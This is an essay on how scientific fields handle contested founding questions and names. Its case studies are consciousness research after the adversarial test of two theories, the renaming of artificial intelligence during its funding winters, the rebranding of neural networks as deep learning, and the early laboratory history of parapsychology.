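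Teams with no stake in either theory ran the experiment on 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional MRI, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, and recorded from electrodes that surgeons had placed inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. Everyone watched faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. Participants had to pick out a few rare targets, such as one particular face. In each block of trials, half of the pictures came from categories irrelevant to the task, so the teams could look at brain activity when people saw a picture but had no reason to report it. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people had been conscious of these pictures too.

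| What the teams tested | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | The prefrontal cortex holds it | The back of the cortex holds it, and the front adds nothing | Both regions distinguished faces from objects. Only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned, and adding the front did not help. |
| What happens while a picture stays on screen | A brief burst at the front when it appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | The front responded when pictures appeared, but none of its 655 electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. At the back, 25 of 657 tracked the duration. |
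| Which areas work in step | A brief link between the front and the areas for faces or objects | A lasting link within the back | The measure chosen in advance supported neither. A second measure found brief links to the front and no lasting ones at the back. |

The missing burst is the most serious problem for the workspace theory. A person's experience plainly changes when a picture vanishes, and the same method found responses to the disappearance in other parts of the brain. The main problem for integrated information theory is the missing link within the back of the cortex. That evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, where one end of the link should have been, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

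Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and acknowledged that they had tested each theory's claims about the brain but not its mathematical or computational core. Supporters could therefore revise a theory's anatomical claims and keep the theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* attributes the problem more to gaps in what researchers can measure than to the theories. Another group, which includes Koch and Tononi, has since published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a plan to repeat the contest in monkeys and mice.

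### The pseudoscience letter

Press coverage of the New York event annoyed many researchers. The neuroscientist Megan Peters complained that most reports mentioned only two theories when dozens exist, and that some called integrated information theory "leading" or "well-established". According to the Swedish science magazine Forskning & Framsteg, her former mentor, Hakwan Lau, began to draft a protest. He and his co-signatories posted it on 15 September 2023. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports 124 signatories, who wanted the theory labelled pseudoscience.

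The signatories objected that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. They also disliked the implications of those claims. If any system that integrates information is conscious, plants might be slightly conscious, and a suitable grid of inactive-looking logic gates might be extremely conscious. The signatories wrote that researchers had a duty to protect the public from scientific misinformation, according to The New York Times (2025).

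In a post that ScienceAlert reproduces, Chalmers replied that the theory had many problems but that the charge was like "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". The letter was boundary work by people inside the field, and fear for the field's reputation drove both sides. According to The Conversation's *Consciousness*, the signatories thought a bad theory would discredit everyone, while their critics thought the accusation would do so.

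The dispute reached *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues) replied that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by what the brain computes.

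The critics have a good point that the core of integrated information theory is hard to test. Nobody can calculate phi for anything but very simple systems, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a grid of logic gates feels something. But the core of the workspace theory is also hard to test directly, so the complaint about the experiment applies to both. Tononi also agreed in advance to conditions under which his predictions would fail, and then co-authored a paper reporting that one of those predictions had failed. That does not fit the label "pseudoscience", which suggests people who avoid being proved wrong.

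### How much of the founding question came back

*Consciousness science* describes a field in "uneasy stasis". One inclusive survey found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Another found that only 15 percent of experiments on the main theories challenged a theory, and only 7 percent tested more than one. When the reviewers mapped the brain scans said to support each of four theories, they got four different pictures, each matching its own theory.

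They see researchers moving from a search for correlates towards tests of theories, and they want more work on what experiences are like. Some researchers already map how similar people find different colours or sounds, then look for the same structure in brain activity. Tononi and his colleagues have tried to derive from their theory why space feels extended and why time seems to flow. These researchers have university posts and publish in ordinary journals, and both public and private funders support the field. So a version of the founding question has returned, which is why a given experience feels the way it does and not some other way. No experiment yet addresses Chalmers's question of why anything feels like anything, although scientists can now discuss it without embarrassment.

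Koch's career fits the entry view. He spent decades on correlates, became one of the most influential people in neuroscience, and then used that position to promote a theory that starts from experience. No surprising discovery forced him to do so, and if anything, the search for a small set of special neurons had stalled. But his career is weak evidence about most of his colleagues. The review found that they still mainly study what consciousness does and pay less attention to how it feels, probably because function is easier to test. This is the kind of drift the loss view predicts.

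It is too soon to be sure how much the return harmed the field. The letter certainly hurt integrated information theory, and Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, point out that the whole field had been orthodox for only three decades. Yet *Nature* published the adversarial test 19 months after the letter, and *Nature Neuroscience* printed both the accusation and the reply. The signatories also attacked a single, unusually bold answer to the founding question. Researchers who study how colours or sounds feel, without claiming that logic gates might have experiences, have not faced a similar letter.

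## Artificial intelligence under other names after its funding crises

Crick and Koch kept the word "consciousness" in their title and postponed only the hardest question about it, but many artificial intelligence researchers gave up more. In the 1990s they avoided the name of their own field, and most had already stopped talking about machines as intelligent as people. By the 2020s both the name and the ambition were back, revived mostly by different people.

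### A name for a grant proposal

The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a funding proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve and improve themselves. They thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these goals, and the Rockefeller Foundation funded the project.

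The name "artificial intelligence" was itself a small reframing, because Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, covered much of the same ground. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on the name's history, quotes John McCarthy's later explanation that he had wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or arguing with him. In *Conjoined Twins* (2023), the first of five columns for *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support. They did very well out of it, and four of the first eleven recipients of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, worked on AI.

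The field's founders asked whether anyone could build a machine with the full range of human intelligence, and they expected a quick answer. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to perform every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. Marvin Minsky promised in 1967 that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. By 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

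### The winter of the 1970s

Popular histories describe two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. They date the first to about 1974–1980 and attribute it to a report that Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote for Britain's Science Research Council.

Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and a "bridge" between the two that included building robots. He praised the automation and the brain research but thought the bridge was doomed. Donald Michie, who ran the Edinburgh laboratory that was the report's main target, replied in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) that the bridge was simply AI. Michie had a stake in the dispute, but his reply has merit, because the Dartmouth conjecture only makes sense if the study of machines and the study of minds are related. He also recalled that the council had already endorsed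 a plan by its own computing committee to increase support for machine intelligence. The council's chairman then commissioned Lighthill personally, and the plan was never carried out. Funding collapsed, and many of the best British researchers went abroad.

It is much less clear that the rest of the world had a winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), Haigh looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society. It had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the supposed worst years, it had 3,500. The society grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977.

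These figures measure interest in the field, not its funding. Haigh accepts that the largest American laboratories may have suffered. ARPA had paid for most of their work with few conditions, but in 1973 Congress barred it from funding research without a direct military purpose. People from those laboratories also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which may be why their bad decade is remembered as the whole field's. And a count of American members can't disprove Michie's account of Britain. Still, membership nearly tripled in five years, so the members were evidently not ashamed of the field's name.

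### Britain pays for AI under another name

British researchers did have reason to be wary of the name "artificial intelligence". In 1983 the government launched the Alvey programme, a £350 million collaboration between universities and industry, in response to Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer project. It included AI research under the title "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Georghiou (2018), drawing on his years evaluating the programme, writes in *To every thing there is a season* that leading AI academics deliberately coined this synonym for AI to avoid the taint of Lighthill's report. Michie gave the same reason for the new name but blamed officials and their advisers from outside AI for it.

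Alvey is about as close as these histories come to an experiment in renaming, since AI researchers got money for AI research under another name. It seems to have worked. According to *Contemporary Cybernetics*, the consultant Erik Arnold evaluated the programme and judged it a big success in reviving British AI, which had dwindled to very few scientists. But the money came from fear of Japan, and computing in general would probably have received it whatever the AI part was called. The new name let officials include a subject that their predecessors had publicly rejected.

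The safer title also affected which research was included. Michie noted that planning, search and logic programming fitted it because researchers could justify them without mentioning AI. Machine learning fitted badly, and individuals and companies had to rescue some of it without government help. By machine learning he mostly meant programs that work out rules from examples, and he could not have known in 1990 that learning from data would become the most important branch of AI.

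### The collapse of expert systems

AI did go through a winter in the late 1980s, which Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying coded rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, drafted rules, tested them on cases and asked the specialist about the mistakes. The best-known example, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Even during the boom, promoters often used "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence".

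Some researchers anticipated the funding crisis. At the American AI association's 1984 meeting, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the big government projects failed, the start-ups closed and the whole field lost its funding. In that case, he said, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

Most of this happened within about five years. DARPA (formerly ARPA) gave up its flagship project to build a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought software to replace expensive experts had to hire other experts to maintain it. DEC had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989, and few firms could afford a similar team. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (2024) that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and didn't fully recover until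 the early 2010s. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily rarer in books, and by 2010 it was less than a third as common as at its peak.

### Who stopped saying "artificial intelligence"

The clearest renaming was in business. Programmers in the 1990s kept automating decisions with coded rules, but they sold the result as "business logic" instead of calling it an expert system, as people would have in the 1980s.

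Alan Mackworth, the president of the American AI association, told a reporter that "people were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers," but that the field was coming back (Boyd, 2005, *Winning car needs no driver*). Edinburgh had a Department of Artificial Intelligence from 1974 until 1998, when it merged with two other departments to form a School of Informatics. The new school combined AI, cognitive science and computer science and needed a broader name anyway, so the change is weak evidence that Edinburgh was avoiding the term. The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* also lists an Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute that kept its name from 1984 to 2019.

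Teachers mostly kept the name. Haigh has seen no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers. In 1991 the main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten areas that every computer science student should cover. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, came out in 1995, in the middle of the AI winter. The name seems to have hurt people most when they needed outside funding, as start-ups and young researchers applying for a first grant did. Tenured professors had less to lose and could go on using it.

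### Was machine learning only a new label?

The popular story that AI researchers called their work "machine learning" until it was safe to call it AI again is partly true. Haigh says the AI winter had stigmatised AI, and that until recently people were more likely to promote neural networks as machine learning or "big data" than as AI.

But many machine learning researchers had never thought of themselves as working on AI. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who has argued that even in the 1950s and 1960s the people working on pattern recognition, many of them in engineering schools, were a largely separate community. By the late 1980s machine learning had its own journal and meetings, and much of it drew on statistics. The methods that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics. Researchers wrote down knowledge as symbols and had computers reason about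 them using rules.

The two approaches differed widely in speech recognition. Most AI researchers thought that a computer would need knowledge of the world to understand a sentence. From the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM instead used a large body of text to estimate which word was likely to come next, then used those estimates to choose between similar sounds. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although it took all night to process one sentence. IBM didn't consider Jelinek's work AI, even though ARPA had funded speech recognition as AI.

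In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, the chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested. More would presumably have accepted if they had just been AI researchers working under another name. Some may have declined because of AI's stigma, but they also had little reason to join a community that had spent decades on methods they didn't use. The leading AI textbooks of the early 1980s left out neural networks altogether, even though "neuron nets" were on the original Dartmouth agenda.

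### Human-level intelligence leaves the textbooks

AI researchers dropped the field's founding question before they dropped its name, whereas the loss view implies that they would have dropped both together. Patrick Winston's popular 1977 textbook gave the field's central goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles that make intelligence possible. In 1983 Elaine Rich chose a definition of AI for her textbook partly because it avoided philosophical arguments about what "artificial" and "intelligence" mean. Both books came out while the field was growing fast and researchers were using its name proudly. In 1991 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any more, and that researchers had retreated into "specialized subproblems".

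Researchers most likely narrowed their questions because they had tried the broader ones and failed. From the 1970s, theorists showed that many of AI's central problems belong to a class that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. Programs that looked impressive in a simplified world of toy blocks didn't work outside it. A researcher who needed to finish a thesis would have narrowed the question whatever the field was called. The safer names came later and probably made it easier not to return to the broader questions.

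A few people kept pursuing human-level AI. In 1983 Doug Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to give a computer enough everyday knowledge that it could learn the rest by reading. By Haigh's account, an industrial consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Cyc never reached its goal, and a private company took it over in 1994. Minsky kept complaining that his colleagues neglected the field's deepest long-range goals, according to *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* in American Scientist, and in 2005 he told the American AI association that no program had the resourcefulness of a two-year-old. Also in 2005, as the sceptic Peter Kassan recounts, Jeff Hawkins, who had made a fortune from the PalmPilot handheld computer, announced a company to pursue human-level AI through neuroscience. Minsky had as much standing as anyone in computing, but he couldn't persuade university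 departments to follow him, and much of the work directly on human-level AI took place in private companies.

By this time "AI" could mean a program that checked mortgage applications, so people who still wanted to pursue the field's original goal needed a more specific term. In the 2000s they began using "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a machine that could handle the full range of problems that people can. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a book they edited in 2007. Haigh credits Shane Legg, who co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010, with popularising it. Haigh also calls talk of AGI a revival of the early dream that AI researchers had gradually distanced themselves from. People worried about extinction later found the term "AI safety" too broad in the same way.

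### The name and the ambition return

A few people returned to the field's founding question before the current boom, including DeepMind's founders, who committed to it in 2010 with private money and a new organisation. Nearly everybody else returned after neural networks won an image recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, OpenAI was founded in 2015, and technology companies were soon spending billions of dollars on research teams.

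At first most of these people still called their work machine learning. Wooldridge wrote that many machine learning experts would be surprised and possibly irritated to see it labelled "AI", because to them AI meant a long list of failed ideas. Haigh thinks this was no longer true by the time Wooldridge's book came out in 2021. People were applying an old name to new technology, whereas the computer industry normally renames old ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh says he is convinced that popular culture explains this, because everyone has seen artificial intelligence in films, while "large language model" sounds technical and unfamiliar. He also thinks the old name made predictions of superhuman machines seem more plausible.

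That explains why companies liked the name, but not why they waited so long to use it. Intelligent computers were just as familiar from films in 1995, when the same words put investors off. What had changed was that the programs worked. By the late 2010s neural networks could transcribe speech, recognise images and beat the best players at Go, and nobody needed to apologise for the label. This is strong evidence for the results view. (Haigh himself doubted in 2025 that language models were getting any closer to AGI. His examples of what chatbots can't do have dated badly, but his history of the name doesn't depend on them.)

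This history also fits the entry view fairly well. The companies relied on methods and people from university groups that had spent years on narrower problems. Ilya Sutskever, for instance, helped build the winning image recognition system as a student in Toronto before he co-founded OpenAI. His generation trained on the working question and then took up the founding question, but they generally had to leave the university to pursue it on a large scale. Haigh describes twentieth-century AI as mostly academic and funded by governments, and today's as mostly commercial and funded by investors.

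Investors may be no more patient than governments. They abandoned expert systems within a few years of the first disappointments, and a company under pressure can drop a research goal without consulting anyone outside. Departments that had adopted safer names tended to return to the term "artificial intelligence" after companies did. In 2019, for example, an institute with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title replaced Edinburgh's Centre for Intelligent Systems and their Applications, which had opened in 2001.

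## Neural networks and the name deep learning

Most machine learning researchers had given up on neural networks by 2006, when those still working on them began calling their work "deep learning". Their victory in a 2012 image recognition contest helped make the term "artificial intelligence" respectable again. Because the new name came six years before that victory, we can see how much the name achieved without it.

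### Why researchers gave up on neural networks

A neural network is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted average of the numbers it receives and calculates an output from it. To train the network, a programmer shows it examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each one, so that the final output moves closer to the right answer. It is hard to know which way to adjust the weights in the middle layers. Backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised in 1986, works this out by starting with the error at the output and going backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. By the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to process cheques. At one point these networks read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone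 by surprise*.

But neural networks did badly on larger and more complicated images, and in the 1990s they gained a strong rival, the support vector machine. It separates two kinds of example by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. This is a convex problem, which means that if no small change can improve a boundary, no other boundary is better, so training is sure to find the best one. Training a neural network may stop at a poor solution because no small change improves it. Support vector machines also worked very well on small datasets, which were all that most researchers had.

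*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) is a history that draws on interviews with French computer scientists. It quotes a deep learning pioneer who heard the same objection to his papers for years: "It's not convex!"

### Were papers rejected for their subject?

In a prologue added to a 2017 reprint of their 2012 ImageNet paper, Hinton and his students recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun has described himself and his collaborators as outcasts who couldn't get their papers published. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when LeCun was a visiting professor at his laboratory, somebody had to volunteer to have lunch with him.

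These people were all speaking after neural networks had succeeded, so evidence from before then is more valuable. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports that the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) had noticed three years earlier that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those that mentioned support vector machines were more likely to be. *The big deal about neural networks* (2016) quotes a passage in which statisticians, who had less at stake, also remember neural networks as "passé" after the mid-1990s.

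Neural networks did have low standing, but a correlation can't show that reviewers were prejudiced, and there was a reasonable case against the networks. The same vision researcher said that only about five laboratories in the world could get them to work, and his wasn't one of them. When LeCun reported that his ten-layer network did as well as a support vector machine, people asked him what was new about it. On the standard test of handwritten digits, Simard and colleagues listed an error rate of 0.6 percent for both the best support vector machine and their own network when each was trained on shifted or slanted digits. Their network reached a record 0.4 percent only when they added distortions that imitated an unsteady hand. Given those figures, a reviewer could sensibly have preferred support vector machines, which had a mathematical guarantee.

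The exclusion was also far from complete. *Science* published a neural network paper by Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov in July 2006. *Deep Learning 2012* is by a blogger who had already suggested in 2011 that neural networks were making a comeback, because that year's International Conference on Machine Learning gave them four sessions.

### A Canadian programme and a useful word

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity with government and private funding, to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. They wanted to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways (Sandusky 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton led the programme for ten years, and LeCun and Andrew Ng were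 early members. The programme held its first summer school in 2005, a week in Toronto for 28 selected participants.

Sandusky was writing for CIFAR's own website, but LeCun and Bengio also give the institute a lot of credit. The group can't have won this money because of the new name, since the programme had "neural" in its title and began two years before anyone in the group was using the new name. CIFAR had been supporting Hinton since 1987, and its confidence in him probably mattered more than any name.

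In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train a network with many layers by training one layer at a time. The first layer received images without labels and learned which combinations of pixels occurred together more often than by chance, such as those that form an edge. Its output became the input for the second layer, which learned combinations of edges, such as corners, and so on (History of Information reproduces a short account). After training every layer this way, the researchers used labelled examples and backpropagation to adjust the whole network. Because the weights already reflected patterns in the images, this final training seemed less likely to settle on a poor solution than if it had started from random weights.

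Cardon and colleagues credit Hinton with introducing the term "deep learning" that year, and he has since joked that the renaming was a conspiracy. "Deep" refers to the number of layers, and it carried none of the bad associations of "neural networks". It also implied that support vector machines were "shallow". Bengio and LeCun argued that this was a real weakness because shallow methods could not capture the complexity of large collections of images or sounds without an impractical amount of computation, which gave supporters of support vector machines a technical claim to answer.

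According to Cardon and colleagues, the group that revived neural networks in the 1980s had already renamed the approach, calling it "parallel distributed processing" to escape the bad reputation of the older name, "connectionism". The new name arrived together with a real advance, backpropagation. The subject was popular for about a decade, but it lost that popularity once the results stalled, despite the new name.

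The second new name didn't win over reviewers immediately. NIPS turned the group down in 2007, so they held their own session at a Vancouver hotel and bused people there. LeCun gave a talk called "Who is afraid of non-convex functions?" and presented several results where neural networks beat support vector machines. He argued that if experiments show something that theory can't guarantee, the theory is inadequate.

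### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team released in 2009. From 2010 she ran an annual contest on part of it, which used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and another 150,000 images for testing. Each program made five guesses about each test image, and the image counted as an error if all five were wrong. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the previous year's.

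The winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on the rest of ImageNet (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 18.2 percent, which would still have won easily. That network had 60 million weights and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games. A network with a similar design that LeCun described in 1998 had only 60,000 weights.

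Li had thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact", Understanding AI reports. Alex Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room in Florence that October. According to a vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed, leading figures in the field objected that the method wouldn't work for other tasks. Li asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he happily replied that they were exactly the same. The researcher was speaking more than five years later and got the winning figure slightly wrong, but the doubts he describes were reasonable, because nobody yet knew whether other groups could repeat the result or whether such a network could find objects within a scene. Within a year or two other groups had done both, and most of the field switched to neural networks. Google bought the Toronto team's new company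 for $44 million within months of the Florence presentation.

The name "deep learning" had little to do with this. The paper's title included the words "neural networks", which had once counted against a submission, and the winners didn't use the 2006 layer-by-layer training method that had launched the new name. They left it out to simplify their experiments, although they expected it to help. In the 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that researchers had been wrong to think it too difficult to train a deep network from random weights, and that such networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power. Researchers later largely dropped layer-by-layer training, which seems to have mattered mostly because it persuaded people to try deep networks again.

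### When the change happened

Cardon and colleagues tried to date the return of neural networks by counting citations. They collected 106,278 publications that used terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning", and 65,522 that used terms from rule-based AI such as "expert system". They compared how many publications from each set were cited in each period from 1935 to 2005. Rule-based AI was ahead from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

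In Cardon and colleagues' maps, neural networks took the lead just when, according to the usual story, their supporters were being marginalized. One explanation for the mismatch is that the maps compare neural networks with rule-based AI, which was collapsing after the failure of expert systems, and leave out support vector machines. The search also covers every scientific field, and scientists elsewhere may not have cared what NIPS reviewers thought. Cardon and colleagues write that the lead came "under the banner of deep learning", but by their own account nobody used that name until 2006. So the maps suggest that neural networks overtook rule-based AI without a new name, but they don't show when neural networks overtook support vector machines.

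Slides from a talk by LeCun (2013) are more useful because they list the leading methods for each task. According to the slides, deep networks arrived in speech recognition in 2010, and networks trained purely on labelled images succeeded in object recognition in 2012. *Deep Learning 2012* also reported wide adoption in speech recognition and called the year's progress "a significant capability breakout". Researchers in both areas could have heard the new name from 2006, yet each group switched when neural networks began to beat its own methods. This is some of the best evidence for the results view.

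### Schmidhuber's objection

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland also kept working on neural networks while they were unpopular, thinks the people who promoted the new name took credit for older work. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a review, "Deep learning", in *Nature*, and he responded with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He complained that they had not cited the first people to run neural networks on graphics cards, in 2004, or the inventor of a component that most image networks use. A network had also set a record on handwritten digits in 2010 with ordinary backpropagation, which suggested to him that better hardware had mattered more than new algorithms.

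He has a good case. Seppo Linnainmaa had worked out the method behind backpropagation by 1970 and Paul Werbos by 1974, long before the 1986 paper that made it famous. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledged that their winning design resembled an earlier one from Schmidhuber's own group. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* also attributes the breakthrough to faster processors and larger datasets rather than to any fundamentally new insight.

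The best reply is that the winners didn't claim to have invented the methods. LeCun had told a room of vision researchers that the models were the same as his old ones. The 2017 prologue traced the winning network back to the 1980s and cited both Linnainmaa and Werbos, though by then Schmidhuber had been complaining for two years. He was still pursuing the matter in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022). A new name probably does encourage students to start reading at the date it was introduced, even if its promoters cite carefully.

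### What the name achieved before 2012

The name may have helped a little with reviewers. In the summer of 2012, a few months before the Florence meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted 13 of the 29 papers submitted under "neural networks and deep learning" but none of the seven submitted under plain "neural networks". It accepted about 27 percent of papers overall, and at that rate all seven would be rejected by chance about one time in nine. People who chose the newer term may also have come from stronger laboratories. Still, the figures are consistent with reviewers taking "deep learning" as a sign that a paper came from a community that was by then in favour.

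The name also gave students and researchers a field to join that didn't sound like a failed idea from the 1980s. It's hard to say how many it attracted, since the CIFAR programme and its summer school were already bringing people together. That community mattered in 2012 because somebody had to know how to train a large network once ImageNet and Nvidia's graphics cards were available. Li had built ImageNet without neural networks in mind, and Nvidia hadn't designed its cards for them. The entry view explains this part of the history well.

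Six years of talk about deep learning didn't persuade most vision researchers to give up their hand-designed methods. One sceptic had told Hinton that he would need results on the realistic images vision researchers used, and Hinton's team then produced those results. Parapsychologists have also kept a small research community going through decades of rejection, but they have never had a comparable result.

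Fewer people took up the founding question than the method. Hinton's group had wanted to understand how the brain learns as well as to build machines that learn, and its 1980s predecessors had hoped to overturn the prevailing theory of the mind. The CIFAR programme continues as Learning in Machines & Brains, but most of the people who took up deep learning after 2012 had practical aims. Cardon and colleagues find that the old ideas about the mind matter much less to them.

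## Parapsychology: rigorous methods without accepted results

Parapsychologists study claimed psychic abilities such as telepathy. They have used laboratories and statistics since about 1930, and some of their safeguards are stricter than those in ordinary psychology. Most scientists still don't accept that they have found anything, so the field is a test of whether careful methods can substitute for results.

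### From mediums to card guessing

Parapsychology was first called psychical research, and England's Society for Psychical Research was founded in 1882. Early researchers collected reports of apparitions, tested mediums who claimed to pass on messages from the dead, and ran some experiments on telepathy. Many of them wanted to know whether a person survives death.

The word "parapsychology" is older than laboratory research in the field. Max Dessoir, a student in Berlin, proposed the German *Parapsychologie* in 1889 in a reply to a hostile article by Ludwig Brunn. *Parapsychologie and Parapsychology* (Sommer, 2020) explains that "Ludwig Brunn" was Dessoir's own pseudonym. J. B. Rhine, an American botanist, took the word from the title of a 1932 textbook by the German philosopher Hans Driesch and used it for his own, much narrower programme at Duke University in North Carolina.

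Rhine was dismissive of Spiritualism and of mediums who seemed to move objects. He set aside the question of survival after death and asked whether living people could identify hidden cards more often than expected by chance. William McDougall, who chaired Duke's psychology department, supported him, and in 1937 the two men started the *Journal of Parapsychology*. Sommer thinks Rhine also benefited from a reaction against the behaviourists, who many scientists felt had gone too far in banning the mind from psychology.

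Rhine published his results in 1934 in *Extra-Sensory Perception*. He said he was writing for psychologists, but Zingrone's *Complicating the Conversation* shows how poorly the book suited them. Of its 87 citations, 82 were to psychical research. Rhine scattered his methods over several chapters and admitted that he might yet find a sheet of data tucked into a book he had been reading. He also wrote that extrasensory perception (ESP) was a natural fact for "the scientifically mature", which was unlikely to persuade anyone who doubted it. Psychical researchers received the book enthusiastically.

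Rhine wrote that newcomers made practice guesses that didn't count, and that recording could begin once someone got at least 3 right out of 10. If a score later fell below 6 in 25, the experimenter could stop recording for the time being. Critics assumed that he had run his formal tests this way too, and the passage troubled his team for years.

These rules are less damaging than they sound. A lucky run in practice doesn't improve someone's chance of guessing the next card, and stopping after a bad run does little harm if the run still counts in the total. But deciding afterwards which guesses were practice could bias the results, and readers of Rhine's book could not check whether anyone had done this.

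### What the statistics can rule out

Rhine's cards carried five symbols, so a person with no psychic ability should be right one time in five. Over n guesses, the expected number of hits is n/5. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total usually differs from that number by luck, is √(n × 1/5 × 4/5). For 2,500 guesses, that gives 500 expected hits with a standard deviation of 20. A total of 600 would be five standard deviations above the expected number, and luck alone would produce a total at least that high less than once in a million such experiments.

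But the calculation doesn't show why the total was high. Suppose the guesser glimpses a fraction f of the cards, perhaps reflected in the experimenter's glasses, and guesses the rest. The expected number of hits is then 2,500f + 500(1 − f), or 500 + 2,000f. This reaches 600 when f is only 0.05, or one card in twenty. A careless scorer who marks one miss in twenty as a hit would produce the same total.

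Collecting more data doesn't solve this. Over n guesses, glimpsing a fraction f of the cards adds 0.8fn hits, while the standard deviation is only 0.4√n, so the excess grows as 2f√n standard deviations. A leak on one card in a hundred would reach five standard deviations after 62,500 guesses. A very large experiment can detect a tiny flaw as easily as a tiny psychic effect. Rhine knew that he had to exclude more than chance. His book also considered and rejected fraud, incompetence, unconscious use of the senses and rational inference, but his critics were not convinced.

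### Admission to the AAAS

Parapsychologists formed the Parapsychological Association in 1957. In 1963 the association applied to affiliate with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had about 300 affiliated societies. The AAAS refused. In 1967 an AAAS committee recommended a second application, while saying that it wanted to encourage research and did not regard ESP as proven, but the board of directors would not put the application to a vote of the full council. Another committee voted down a third application in 1968.

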